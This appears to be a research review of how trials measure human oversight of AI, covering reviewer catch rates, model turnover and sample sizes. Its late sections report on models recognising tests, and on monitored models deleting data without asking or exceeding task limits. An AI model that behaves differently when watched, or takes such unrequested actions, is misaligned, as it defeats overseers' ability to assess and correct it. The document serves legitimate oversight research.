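*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments in which 1,222 participants worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Participants who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so the difference probably reflects lower effort, or frustration at losing the tool, rather than lost skill.

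In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested 67 people at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

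The results measured each day before people used the chatbot are less worrying. Accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. If people had lost a skill, they should have done about as badly at the start of a session as at the end. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the larger fall. Because everyone used the chatbot, the study can't show how much accuracy would have fallen without it.

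### Designs that take time into account

A longer trial helps, but one average for the whole period would mix early and late effects. It is more informative to report the effect by week, with a control group throughout. In this imaginary trial of a warning, the figures are catch rates:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| Without the warning | 55% | 48% | 47% |
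| Difference | 15 points | 12 points | 5 points |

The catch rate in the group without the warning might be falling because people get used to being watched. The shrinking difference between the groups suggests that the warning is losing its effect. However, such a trial needs many errors to measure these changes precisely. If each group reviews 1,000 outputs a week and 2% are wrong, each weekly catch rate is based on 20 errors and has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

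In a staggered rollout, sites receive the tool at different times in random order. On any date, researchers can compare sites that have had it for months with sites that have just started or are still waiting. The four Polish centres all introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021, before screening was suspended in January. If two centres had waited until summer, the suspension would have affected centres with and without AI. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues notes that companies often release products in phases anyway, which makes this design fairly cheap. Its weakness is that the comparison ends once every site has the tool.

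Crossover trials, like the one with lung pathologists, can overstate the benefit of AI if doctors come to depend on it. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 30% of patients before they have used AI, 34% with it, and 26% without it once they depend on it. If half of them start with AI, half start without it, and then they switch, the average is 34% with AI and 28% without, an apparent gain of 6 points. The first period alone gives the correct gain of 4 points for doctors new to the tool. A break between periods helps only if the dependence fades during it.

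Carry-over can also hide a benefit. The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues began in the same network of clinics four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended. Some officers in its control group may therefore have used AI Consult shortly before the trial. If they learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's value.

To measure loss of skill directly, researchers can take the AI away from everyone at the end of the trial and give both groups the same new cases. Changes in season or patients then affect both groups equally. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic cases without AI in daily practice, but cautions that clinicians are likely to get more help on harder cases, so in a simple comparison the effect of harder cases could look like an effect of the AI. Repeating the test after a week or two would help distinguish lost skill from frustration.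 A separate test with planted AI errors would show whether any loss of skill also makes clinicians catch fewer of them.

### Fictitious threats in real luggage

Airports use threat image projection to keep measuring vigilance during ordinary work. While a security officer examines X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a passenger's bag. If the officer reports the threat, the software reveals that it was fictitious, and if the officer lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. The airport can then estimate how many threats its officers catch without waiting for real threats. Evans and colleagues used the same idea when they inserted 50 cancer cases into radiologists' normal work.

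A similar scheme for AI review would need planted errors that resemble the AI's own, including new kinds as the AI changes. A hospital or software company could collect mistakes that its reviewers caught or that were found later, but this would leave out mistakes nobody has noticed. The scheme would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. This is easy at an airport, where the planted gun is only an image on a screen. A false diagnosis in a patient's record could lead a nurse to give the wrong drug, so the software would have to hold the output back until someone had removed the error.

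The scheme would also have to measure false overrides and include enough planted errors to be informative. With one planted error a week, a reviewer would see about 50 a year, and a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That is too imprecise to rank individuals, but the combined results could still help monitor a large department.

Planting more errors would give faster results but could change the behaviour being measured. If a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs a month and 20 are wrong, adding 20 planted errors nearly doubles the error rate. People tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than in a department that doesn't plant errors. Adding only two a month would hardly affect the error rate, but collecting the same number of results would take ten times as long.

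Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. They might blame the AI for the planted errors and override more of its correct answers. If managers punished low scores, reviewers would have a reason to warn each other about the tests. An organisation could check for some of these problems by randomly varying how many planted errors each reviewer receives, then comparing how often reviewers override correct answers and how many real mistakes later come to light.

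## Does a trial result survive the next model?

Longer trials give better evidence about lasting effects, but the AI is more likely to have changed by the time anyone reads the results. Model turnover, in which the AI that a trial tested is replaced or updated without notice, has already affected several of the trials described above.

| Trial | AI model | Results released | Model shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
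| Law students | o1-preview | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Nigerian clinics | o1-mini | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| Kenyan clinics | GPT-4o | June 2026 | October 2026 or January 2027, depending on the version |

The Nigerian study used one fixed version of o1-mini throughout, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry. OpenAI announced that model's retirement four weeks before the clinics saw their last study patient and shut it down before the results came out, so nobody can now repeat the study with the same model. The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company has retired or plans to retire.

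Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last Kenyan patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper almost eleven months later. By then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), although other companies' software could still use it. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such a tool can do. The exact model the clinics used is also unclear. The paper names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, and OpenAI lists standard versions from May, August and November 2024 but none from May 2025.

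Companies can release several new models during even a fairly short trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, some with AI and some without. Those with AI gained access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. According to an essay published by METR, companies launched four new frontier models (the most capable available) during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, including designing the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The results appeared six months after the last session. AI companies, by contrast, typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

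### Problems that trial practitioners describe

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led by the research organisation RAND, covers these problems more broadly. The 16 experts discussed 16 studies, three of which they did not expect anyone to publish. Most of the studies compared people with and without AI, and only one expert worked at an AI company. The interviews therefore show which problems occur, but not how common they are in trials of oversight.

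A developer can change a model during a study without telling the researchers. An expert who worked on a cybersecurity study noticed that supposedly the same model had started refusing more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers can also change the instructions, safety filters or tools around a model without changing its name.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that affect all participants alike from those that don't. Suppose a hospital tests a warning by showing it to half of its doctors, and during the trial an update to the AI reaches all of them on the same day. The comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two models. If the warning raised the catch rate by ten percentage points with the old model and not at all with the new one, the trial might show a gain of five points, which is wrong for both models.

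An update to the AI distorts a trial's result more if it reaches only one group. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the AI's errors and never override a right answer, and the update cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 5%. The error rate after the doctors' review is then 4% with the old model and 2% with the new one. If only the doctors who are shown a warning get the update, the warning will appear to have halved the number of errors even if it had no effect.

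Another problem is that people in the control group may use AI anyway. One expert pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI occasionally. That is a low number, but a hospital could hardly control its doctors' phones and computers as strictly.

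The experts also said that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on a new model, as they can with a benchmark test. They have to recruit new people, and people recruited six months later will have more experience with AI than the first group had. A difference between the two trials could then come from the model, the participants or both.

### METR's second experiment

METR tried to repeat its early-2025 trial with newer tools but ran into a more basic problem. The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

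| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new data are too weak to show that the returning developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster within a year, because there were only ten of them and both new intervals include no change. METR itself considers the data unreliable for estimating how much AI speeds developers up.

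The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Coding agents had become popular during 2025, and some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

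Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others let an agent work in the background while they did something else, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so comparing only the times could be misleading.

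METR thinks its new estimates of the time saved are probably too low. It bases this partly on conversations with the developers, who had misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

### How a vanishing control group biases the result

Suppose developers have equal numbers of two kinds of task, and each task takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time to nine hours for ordinary tasks and to four hours for tasks that suit it well. Across all tasks, it saves 35% of the time. If developers keep half of the tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of about 27%. If they keep all of them out, it will measure 10%.

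The trial's comparison is still fair in this example, because the tasks developers submit are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The 10% estimate is correct for ordinary tasks but wrong for developers' work as a whole. The bias also grows as AI improves, because developers are least willing to do by hand the tasks where it helps most. A series of such trials could show a steady effect while the true effect rose.

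Unfinished tasks are a worse problem because they bias the comparison. Suppose half of the tasks take 5 hours without AI and half take 15, and AI saves 20% on both. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average finished task takes 8.3 hours without AI and 8 hours with it. The saving appears to be only 4%, because many of the long tasks are missing from the group without AI. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing tasks that developers expected to take equally long, but not if developers abandon the tasks that turn out harder than expected.

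The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this pattern in METR's data. AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. TFD also made a rough allowance for missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimate to 20%. That figure depends on assumptions about tasks nobody observed, and TFD presents it as an illustration rather than a best guess.

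METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

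Trials of oversight are partly protected from this problem, because nobody in an error trial or a safeguard trial has to work without AI. Comparing a human who uses AI with the AI alone doesn't require anyone to either. But researchers need an unaided group to test whether AI improves on the unaided human, or whether people are losing skill. Safeguard trials can also lose participants if the safeguard is tedious, as may have happened when Ghosh and colleagues asked people extra questions about each plan.

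### When a better AI makes review harmful

A new model can reverse a trial's conclusion even if the people who check it behave exactly as before. Review helps only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that the AI's error rate *e* has to be higher than

*f* / (*c* + *f*)

With a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%, the break-even point is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

| AI's error rate | Missed errors | False overrides | Error rate after review |
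|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 3% | 1.2% | 4.85% | 6.05% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.95% | 5.35% |

A trial with the AI that errs 10% of the time would correctly show that review helps. If the hospital then switches to the AI that errs 3% of the time, the same review doubles the error rate.

This calculation is probably too kind to the reviewer, because it keeps the catch rate at 60%. A better AI may have stopped making the mistakes that people easily notice. Here is an example with 1,000 outputs, in which reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones:

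| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 9 |
| Overall catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden | 45 | about 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | about 70 |

The reviewers catch each kind of error as often as before, but their overall catch rate has halved. The new AI makes 70 fewer errors than the old one, but only about 15 fewer reach patients. At a catch rate of 30%, the break-even point rises to about 14%, so review would make matters worse even for an AI that errs 10% of the time. Merali's trial, in which people's written work did not improve with better models, is at least consistent with this pattern.

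There is some evidence that the errors of a good AI are hard to catch. Most of the AI errors that the lung pathologists missed were in cases they had also got wrong on their own. But this evidence comes from one system doing one task, and a new model could instead make strange mistakes that anyone would notice.

Reviewers might adapt to a better AI too. If they came to trust it, overrode only 1% of its right answers and caught 30% of its errors, the error rate after review would be about 3.1%, almost the same as for the AI alone.

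The break-even point treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an AI error rate below 7.7% does not by itself mean that a hospital should stop checking the AI. With the newer AI and a catch rate of 30%, review prevents 9 errors and causes about 49. Review is still worthwhile if each error it prevents would have done more than about 5.4 times as much harm as each one it causes. That may well be true if reviewers mainly catch missed cancers and cause unnecessary follow-up scans.

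### Which findings last

The example suggests that a trial's finding about how often people catch a given kind of error should stay valid longer than its overall result. The overall result is the net benefit of review, which depends on how many errors the AI makes and of what kind, and both can change with every new model. How people respond to a particular error depends more on the reviewer, the task and how the software displays the answer.

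The Nigerian study shows the difference. Health workers in the study filtered an LLM's advice little better than chance. Abaluck and colleagues found that the LLM's recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it.

The health workers followed about 37% of the good recommendations and 34% of the bad ones, which brings almost no benefit when half the advice is bad. For every 100 recommendations, they would adopt about 18 good ones and 17 bad ones. If a better model gave 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones, the same health workers would adopt about 30 good ones and 7 bad ones. Their plans would improve a great deal even though they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The finding that the LLM brought little benefit may therefore not hold for o1-mini's successors, while the finding about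 poor filtering could.

That second finding still needs testing with other models. Better advice may be easier to recognise, or its mistakes may be more persuasive. But people have accepted wrong advice from very different systems, including radiologists using the simulated mammogram tool and doctors in Pakistan using ChatGPT. The exact catch rates are less likely to last than that tendency, because people's trust in AI changes with experience.

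If a trial reports catch rates for each kind of error, a hospital can update its result without repeating the whole trial. With two kinds of error, the final error rate is

*e*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *c*₂) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of outputs with each kind of error and add up to *e*. The hospital would run the new model on old cases with known answers, count its errors of each kind, and use the catch rates from the trial. This is much cheaper than recruiting new doctors, but somebody has to find the new model's errors first, and the subtle ones are the easiest to miss. The formula also can't help with a kind of error that the trial never included.

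Agweyu and colleagues plan to make this sort of work easier by publishing the anonymised notes and AI advice from the 2,000 visits their panel reviewed. Other researchers could give the same notes to a newer model and compare its advice with GPT-4o's, but they would not learn how the clinical officers would have responded to the new advice.

### Ways to keep up with new models

The simplest way to stop a model from changing during a trial is to use a frozen version. Paskov and colleagues report that experts want developers to guarantee access to fixed versions for the length of a study and to label each version clearly. A frozen version makes the comparison within a trial more reliable, but it doesn't keep the result current, because a hospital that reads the trial may no longer be able to buy the version that was tested.

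Frozen versions also don't last long. OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster, but its shutdown list shows only three months' notice for the last standard versions of GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access after a shutdown. Researchers can keep a model with downloadable weights for as long as they like, though this helps only if the hospitals or companies concerned would use such a model.

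Researchers can learn more about the next model by testing several models in one trial. If the catch rate falls steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, they could reasonably expect it to fall further with a stronger one, although a trend across today's models may not continue. METR's essay notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But dividing 400 reviewers equally among four models makes the margin of error for each model twice as wide as it would be with all 400 on one.

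The essay also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and add new models as companies release them, so researchers wouldn't have to start over with each model. But if everyone who joins in March uses the old model and everyone who joins in September uses the new one, a difference between the groups could come from the later group's six extra months of experience with AI. To separate that effect from the effect of the new model, researchers would have to keep assigning some newcomers to the old model after the new one arrives. Using the same set of planted errors throughout would also show whether reviewers' responses were changing over time.

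METR's essay mainly proposes running a trial about every six months, with faster benchmark tests for the models released in between. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people achieve with AI. At the price of the biology trial, two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million, although the essay describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Trials in which people review written cases should cost much less than eight weeks of laboratory work.

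This plan depends on a stable relationship between benchmark scores and trial results, which one or two trials can't establish. In Bean and colleagues' trial, an LLM's exam scores poorly predicted how well people did when they used it. For oversight, a benchmark would have to predict both how many mistakes a model makes and how often reviewers catch them. According to the essay, the plan is also suitable only if a company can still tighten safeguards when a later trial finds a problem and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

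For a hospital or company that already uses AI, a phased rollout is probably the most practical of these remedies. When a new model replaces an old one, the organisation could switch its departments in random order and compare the two models on the same dates, with the usual reviewers in place. Nobody would have to work without AI. A good time to do this is between the announcement of the old model's retirement and its shutdown, when both models are available. OpenAI already advises customers to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost before they switch, but that comparison leaves out the people who check the outputs.

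A rollout of this kind would show whether reviewers with the new model make fewer errors than reviewers with the old one. To find out whether the reviewers still help, the organisation would also have to save each AI answer before anyone edits it, and later check a random sample of the original and final answers against the truth.

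## Which failures are beyond the reach of a trial?

Checking a random sample of answers, as a hospital might after switching models, is a good way to count common mistakes. But if an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of containing one. A trial of a safeguard against such mistakes needs far more than 500 cases, because it has to show that harm occurs less often in one group than in the other.

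### Halving a harm of one in a thousand

To compare two proportions, researchers need approximately this many cases in each group:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of cases that end in harm without the safeguard, and *p*₂ is the share with it. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. In words, researchers square the sum of the two *z* values, multiply the result by the combined variability of the two groups, and divide by the square of the difference they want to detect.

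| Harm without the safeguard | Cases per group to detect a fall by half | Cases per group to detect a fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2,300 | 10,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 22 million |

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, was just large enough to detect whether a safeguard halves a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. If the harm is 100 times rarer, a trial needs 100 times as many cases. If the safeguard prevents a quarter of the harm instead of half, a trial needs nearly five times as many.

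The formula treats every case as independent, which makes these numbers too low for most trials of oversight. Agweyu and colleagues planned their Kenyan trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers assumed they needed 1.5 times as many. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients brings the total for both groups to about 7,700, and they aimed for 9,000. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, they would have needed about 32,000 patients in total, even if nobody dropped out.

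Deaths and hospital stays were much rarer than treatment failure, affecting 17 of the 4,654 patients in the control group. By the formula, detecting a 25% reduction would take about 120,000 patients before allowing for clustering. This agrees with the simulated figure of more than 100,000 that the researchers cite. They decided not to extend the trial. They also say nobody has settled which outcome is best for testing a general-purpose tool in primary care, because measures for a single disease miss most of what the tool does.

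### When nothing goes wrong

A trial may record no serious failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from this that a treatment is harmless, and recommends the rule of three. If no failures occur in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because, if the failure rate were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases would be only about 5%.

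A trial with no failures in 3,000 cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital network that used the AI a million times a year would have about 1,000 failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the same calculation applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients were children, the upper bound on the failure rate for children is 1 in 50.

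In the Kenyan trial, independent reviewers linked no serious adverse event to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients whose officers had it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 640 harmed patients per million visits. Even this bound assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every serious harm the tool caused, and that all such harm appeared within 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues say that the lack of an observed difference is not evidence that care with and without the tool was equally safe.

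The rule is also of little use for harms that happen without AI. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the painkiller, so they added a comparison group. A hospital that wants to know whether AI causes missed cancers has the same difficulty, because doctors also miss cancers on their own. It has to compare two rates, which again requires the large numbers in the table.

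### From a catch rate to an estimate of risk

Trials can still measure how well people catch dangerous errors, because researchers can plant the errors. If reviewers catch 60% of 200 planted errors, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It is somewhat wider if a few reviewers see many errors each, about 9 points for 20 reviewers who see ten each and differ moderately in skill.

Estimating the risk of a rare harm from such a catch rate requires an assumption about how often the AI makes the error. If the AI makes a dangerous error in 1 of 10,000 outputs and reviewers miss 40% of these errors, then 4 in 100,000 outputs will contain a dangerous error that nobody stopped. The trial measured only the 40%, so the final figure is a modeled estimate and not a trial result. If the true error rate could be ten times higher or lower than assumed, so could the risk, whereas the uncertainty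 in the catch rate changes the estimate by less than a fifth.

Developers can estimate some error rates in tests without human participants, and these tests can be much larger than trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test this large can detect when a rate near 1 in 1,000 falls by half. But the simulation included no programmers who might have stopped the model, and the counts depend on what the monitor detected.

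The estimate of 4 in 100,000 also assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. If the real errors are so different that reviewers miss them all, the risk is 10 in 100,000, or 2.5 times as high. The higher the measured catch rate, the more the estimate depends on this assumption. If reviewers caught 99% of the seeded errors, the estimated risk would be 1 in a million, but the true risk could be 100 times as high.

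A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers find the same errors hard to spot. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will both miss 16% if their misses are unrelated, but up to 40% if they miss the same ones. Misses can overlap when they are concentrated on hard cases, as they were among the lung pathologists.

Errors can also come in bursts. A faulty update might make an AI recommend the wrong dose of a drug for every patient who takes it, until somebody notices. If this happens once a year on average, a 12-week trial has about a 79% chance of running without such a burst, however many patients it enrols. Reviewers might catch a burst more easily than scattered errors, because the same strange dose keeps appearing. Or they might accept the dose every time, because they share a gap in their knowledge. A trial that spreads seeded errors thinly over ordinary work can't show which is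 more likely.

### Who gets worse when the average improves

If reviewers catch 65% of errors with a warning and 60% without it, every reviewer may have gained five points, or half may have gained 20 points while the other half lost 10. When each reviewer works under only one condition, the two averages can't show which happened, because nobody sees how the same person would have done under the other condition.

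In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) could measure how AI affected each radiologist because all 140 worked both with and without it. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a fractured rib, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the 136 radiologists who also completed a survey, the half who benefited most from AI improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36, so the average effect was close to zero. Both changes are fairly small compared with the radiologists' average errors without AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

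Dividing people by how much they gained will produce a better half and a worse half even if the differences are due to chance alone. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling each radiologist's result towards the average, but the size of the gap is still uncertain.

The researchers also could not predict who would benefit. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging, earlier use of AI tools and skill without AI made no reliable difference. Regression to the mean made weaker radiologists seem to gain more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases. The pattern was no longer significant when they measured the two on separate cases.

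Yu and colleagues suggest testing how each radiologist responds to AI before deciding who should have it. Such a test would have to be long, because even 50 planted errors per person are too few to rank radiologists reliably.

The quality of the advice had a much larger effect than the characteristics of the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, the radiologists' estimates improved by 0.68 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates got worse by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). The first result comes from 176,130 judgements and the second from only 371, so pooling them would lower the average benefit only from 0.68 to about 0.64 points. The damage from very bad advice would barely show in a trial's pooled figure.

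In a small study, one person can produce most of an average gain. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists who looked for a type of bowel blockage in children's X-rays. With AI, they correctly cleared 93% of the X-rays without a blockage, up from 77.1%. One radiologist improved by 37.6 percentage points, so the other two gained only about five points on average. Two of the three also found slightly fewer blockages with AI, though these changes could be due to chance.

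### Questions that nobody can grade

Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if somebody knows which outputs are wrong. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the court could at least observe what people did after their release. Some questions people might give an AI have no answer key, such as which of two policies will work better over the next 50 years. On such questions, a trial could still show that a safeguard makes reviewers change more of the AI's answers, but not whether the changes are improvements.

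Recchia and colleagues describe a substitute called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a subject in which an AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants use a checking method to judge the AI's answers, and the researchers score their judgements against answers that experts know to be right.

Sandwiching measures how often novices catch an AI's mistakes on questions experts can grade, but what matters in the end is whether experts can check a stronger AI on questions nobody can grade. To infer that a method that works for the novices will also work for the experts, one has to assume that both AIs' mistakes can be detected in the same way, which may not be true if the stronger AI contradicts itself less often.

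An early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an LLM answered difficult questions better than either the people or the LLM alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the LLM were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and accepting the LLM's answer to the rest.

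That strategy can score higher than the LLM alone without anyone checking the LLM's reasoning. Suppose the LLM gets 75% of questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20% of all questions, including 20% of those the LLM gets wrong. Together they score 80%. This advantage disappears if a stronger LLM correctly answers every question the person can, and there is none on questions nobody knows the answer to.

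Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that their participants probably couldn't answer from what they already knew, and the advantage over the LLM alone disappeared. This result doesn't rule out better methods, such as some form of debate. Sandwiching is an inexpensive way to reject methods that fail even when experts can grade the answers.

When a method succeeds, it is harder to know how far the success extends. The AI's mistakes differ, and reviewers may also be more willing to defer to an AI they believe is better than any expert. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent, reasoning that nobody would otherwise pay them to evaluate it.

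### When an AI recognises a test

Random assignment balances the people in a trial, but it doesn't make the AI's behaviour typical. If an AI behaves differently when its input looks like a test, reviewers in both groups see the altered behaviour. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the AI's mistakes differ in kind or number from those it will make at work, and recruiting more reviewers doesn't change that.

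OpenAI's system card reports signs that GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests. In the simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the real work on which the simulation was based, although a mix of models had done that work. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, Astra's rate was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model would behave well elsewhere.

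These signs don't prove that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement. But the comparison excludes only tasks in which the written reasoning showed awareness, and a model may respond to features of a test without mentioning them.

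Tests could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes went beyond the limits of the task, and its reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much considering this possibility influenced the model's actions. Because researchers don't know the direction of the error, they can't correct a trial's result by adding a fixed allowance.

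The problem may be growing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer model's system card.

Test awareness also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that test cases resemble later ones. If the AI behaves differently in use, 100,000 tests without a failure do not show that its failure rate in use is below 3 in 100,000. OpenAI likewise warns that seeing no failures does not establish that its model is reliable across settings.

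Seeded errors avoid part of this problem, because researchers choose the errors and can measure whether people catch them however the AI behaves. A trial during real work comes closer to the AI's normal behaviour, because the AI does its ordinary job while researchers randomly assign the safeguard to some reviewers and not others. But if the AI misbehaves only in a situation that comes up once every few years, neither group is likely to encounter it during the trial.

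## Should claims that oversight makes an AI system safe have to rest on trials?

Lawmakers and companies have to decide what evidence to require before anyone can claim that human oversight makes an AI system safe. The strictest standard would require a preregistered randomized trial with a relevant outcome and enough participants to detect the claimed effect, but current rules require much less.

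### What the rules require now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and emergency triage. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Annex III systems sold before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

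The Act requires developers to test their systems and document how they assessed the oversight measures. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require a trial with reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that it falls mainly on developers even though the workplace also causes the bias. An inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning, but not whether a doctor remembered it while working. Measuring awareness is also a poor substitute for measuring whether reviewers catch errors, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice.

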